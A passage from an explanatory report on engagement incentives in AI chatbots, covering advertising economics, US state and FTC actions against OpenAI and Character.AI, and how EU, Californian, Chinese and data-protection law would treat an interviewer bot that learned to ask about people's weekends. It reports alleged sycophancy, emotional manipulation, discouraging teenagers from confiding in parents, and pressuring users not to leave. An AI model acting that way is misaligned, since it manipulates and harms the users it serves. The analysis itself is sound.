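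Critics usually associate addictive design with advertising, because social media companies earn more when people scroll for longer. ChatGPT shows adverts below replies, so more replies can mean more adverts. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. If each reply cost one cent and each click earned $4, OpenAI would lose money at one click per 500 replies (0.8 cents per reply) but make money at one click per 300 (about 1.3 cents per reply).

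Payment by the click also makes some conversations far more valuable than others. A ten-minute chat about which tent to buy could earn more than a whole night of talk about a break-up. OpenAI aims to keep adverts away from sensitive conversations, and its ad policies define a category of personal vulnerability that includes grief and loneliness. If these safeguards work, a lonely user's late-night conversation earns the company nothing from adverts. Users whom OpenAI identifies as under 18 earn it no advertising money either, because it doesn't show them adverts. The company could still gain if such users later subscribe, or if they also talk about things they want to buy.

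An advertising business may therefore have more reason to learn what people want than to prolong conversations. When users allow personalisation, OpenAI selects adverts based partly on their wider use of ChatGPT. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start personalising adverts and other content using people's conversations with its AI. In both cases, a remark about a coming holiday can be worth money, and a question about the user's weekend would be a good way to prompt one. This gives the company something like a data-quality reward, even if nobody trains the chatbot on that reward.

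OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it never sells users' data to advertisers. It also offers ways to avoid adverts, such as letting people on the free plan turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages, which suggests that the adverts help pay for the extra messages. Communicate, a trade publication, reports that OpenAI ranks user trust above revenue when making internal decisions, but also that Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher, has warned about the commercial incentives. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust a model's answers if a company trained it to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI says it doesn't do this, but its answers could still come to suit advertisers if it ran A/B tests and kept the versions that earned more.

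### Investigations into engagement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began studying companion chatbots in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information. Among other things, it asked how they make money from users' engagement. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

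The FTC's 2026 subpoenas are part of an investigation into possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed sending them to OpenAI and Anthropic and wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the reported topics relate only indirectly to engagement.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on user engagement and retention, advertising, and its handling of health data, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. New York and California lead the coalition of states behind the investigation, and OpenAI says it is cooperating.

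### What the states allege against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General (2026) alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature, which was on by default, let the chatbot reinforce whatever people had told it, "drawing users further and further into engagement". The state also alleges that people often reveal private facts about their health, money and relationships because ChatGPT prompts them to. According to the Miami Herald, Florida claims OpenAI's motive is that longer conversations give it more data and make users more likely to buy subscriptions.

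The claim about motive is plausible. Extra messages can bring in more subscription revenue than they cost, as in the calculation above, and OpenAI uses consumers' conversations to improve ChatGPT by default. But an incentive doesn't show that the company acted on it. Florida bases only its allegations about the defendants' public statements on personal knowledge. It makes the rest "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved. In a reply quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, OpenAI pointed to its protections for minors, including age prediction and tools for parents.

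On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states filed separate suits but coordinated them, share lawyers and use long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they argue that OpenAI engineered the chatbot to be agreeable so that users would trust it.

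Arizona makes the allegation closest to the concern about data-quality rewards. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the state alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Chat logs could be used to check whether this happened, but not whether a reward taught the model to do it.

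*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that it shows break reminders during long use. The average is some evidence that ChatGPT doesn't capture most teenagers' attention, but it could hide a small group of heavy users. If 95% of teenagers spent 8 minutes a day and 5% spent 140, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The states are mostly concerned with the heavy users, and OpenAI could answer them better by publishing the whole distribution.

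Some of the behaviour may have changed. Fortune notes that all the allegations might concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

The courts may never decide whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT for engagement. A state can win a claim about false safety promises by showing that the company misled the public, whether the sycophancy was deliberate or an accident of training. Companies can also settle before a court rules. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion in a settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger safety measures for children, but the settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true.

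### The cases against Character.AI

The best-known lawsuit against Character.AI has ended. Megan Garcia filed it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's characters, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to go ahead. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product.

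If a chatbot's learned tactics for keeping users count as part of a product's design under that ruling, a plaintiff may be able to challenge them without showing that anyone at the company wrote the words or wanted them. But at that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would be enough to win. The ruling therefore didn't establish that Character.AI designed its characters to be addictive, or that they caused the death. The company and several families, including Garcia's, agreed to settle in January 2026.

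Kentucky sued Character.AI in the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the law firm representing the state had a leading role in the litigation over opioids and social media addiction. The article predicted that other states would follow. They did, though the largest group sued OpenAI rather than Character.AI.

So far, the clearest evidence about companies' engagement goals has come from their own technical reports and journalists' interviews with employees. The new cases could add a great deal to this evidence if they go far enough for lawyers to obtain A/B test results and records of how developers weighted each reward.

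### Would the law reach the weekend question?

Most rules on manipulative AI were written to address deliberate exploitation. The AI interviewer that learned to ask about people's weekends is a useful test of them because nobody intended the tactic, and the question is harmless for most people.

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

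A company can break this rule without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour, because the rule includes the words "or the effect". The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but the European Commission's non-binding guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without its provider intending it to. Lack of intent therefore probably wouldn't be a defence for the interviewer's developers.

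The bot's small talk would almost certainly not meet the requirement of significant harm. Seven wasted minutes don't qualify, and a question about the weekend probably doesn't appreciably impair anyone's judgement. The case would be stronger if an employer used the bot and a worker relaxed, criticised her manager and lost her job. Even then, a court would probably care less about the small talk than about whether the employer had misled her about who would read her answers.

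A companion app that learned to stop people from leaving is a more likely target, since the Act's recitals include harm that builds up over time. Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so loneliness alone may not count.

California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several interactions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

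None of these requirements restricts small talk. The law probably doesn't cover the university's interviewer at all, because it talks to each person once and because bots used only for business operations are exempt. The law does cover companion apps, but they may chat about the weekend for any length of time if they meet its requirements.

An earlier version of the bill went much further, requiring operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. It covered the chatbot's behaviour regardless of anyone's intent, so it would have applied to a companion app that learned small talk by accident. It was also very broad, since "Would you like a shopping list?" encourages a response, and so does asking a distressed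 user whether they are safe. Attempts to keep people talking after they have said goodbye are easier to recognise and harder to defend, so a narrower rule might have banned those instead.

China's internet regulator took that approach in draft rules on human-like interactive services, which it released for comment in December 2025. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer an easy way to exit and couldn't obstruct users who want to leave. They would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Like the deleted Californian text, the ban on obstructing an exit concerns what the service does, so it should apply to a farewell that pressures users to stay, whether a designer wrote it or the model learned it.

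Another part of the draft depends more on intention, because it would bar providers from making it a *design goal* to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence. A company whose chatbot became clingy by accident could say it never had such a goal. A regulator might answer that choosing retention as the reward was itself a design decision, but retention isn't the same as dependence. The draft would also ban using algorithmic manipulation or emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions, but telling a survey about one's weekend hardly counts as an unreasonable decision. The rules might not cover the university's interviewer anyway, because they apply to services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally.

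The draft would generally require providers to get a user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations or sensitive personal information. Without that consent, a company would find it harder to train on what keeps people talking, though it could still compare two versions of its chatbot by counting return visits.

Older laws may work better than the new ones. American consumer protection law forbids practices that mislead people about something important to them, and the FTC doesn't generally have to prove that a company meant to deceive. If a company promised not to optimise for time spent and then chose between versions by session length, a regulator could challenge the promise without first showing that the longer sessions hurt anyone. The weekend question alone would make a weak case, unless the developers had told respondents something false about it, such as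 that every question was needed for the research.

European data protection law applies most directly to the interviewer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of collecting it. A survey of working conditions doesn't require a record that someone spent Saturday at a hospital with her father. The rule applies whether or not anyone intended the bot to ask, and no one has to show significant harm. The university could largely meet the objection by deleting the answer immediately, but the bot would still have an incentive to ask.
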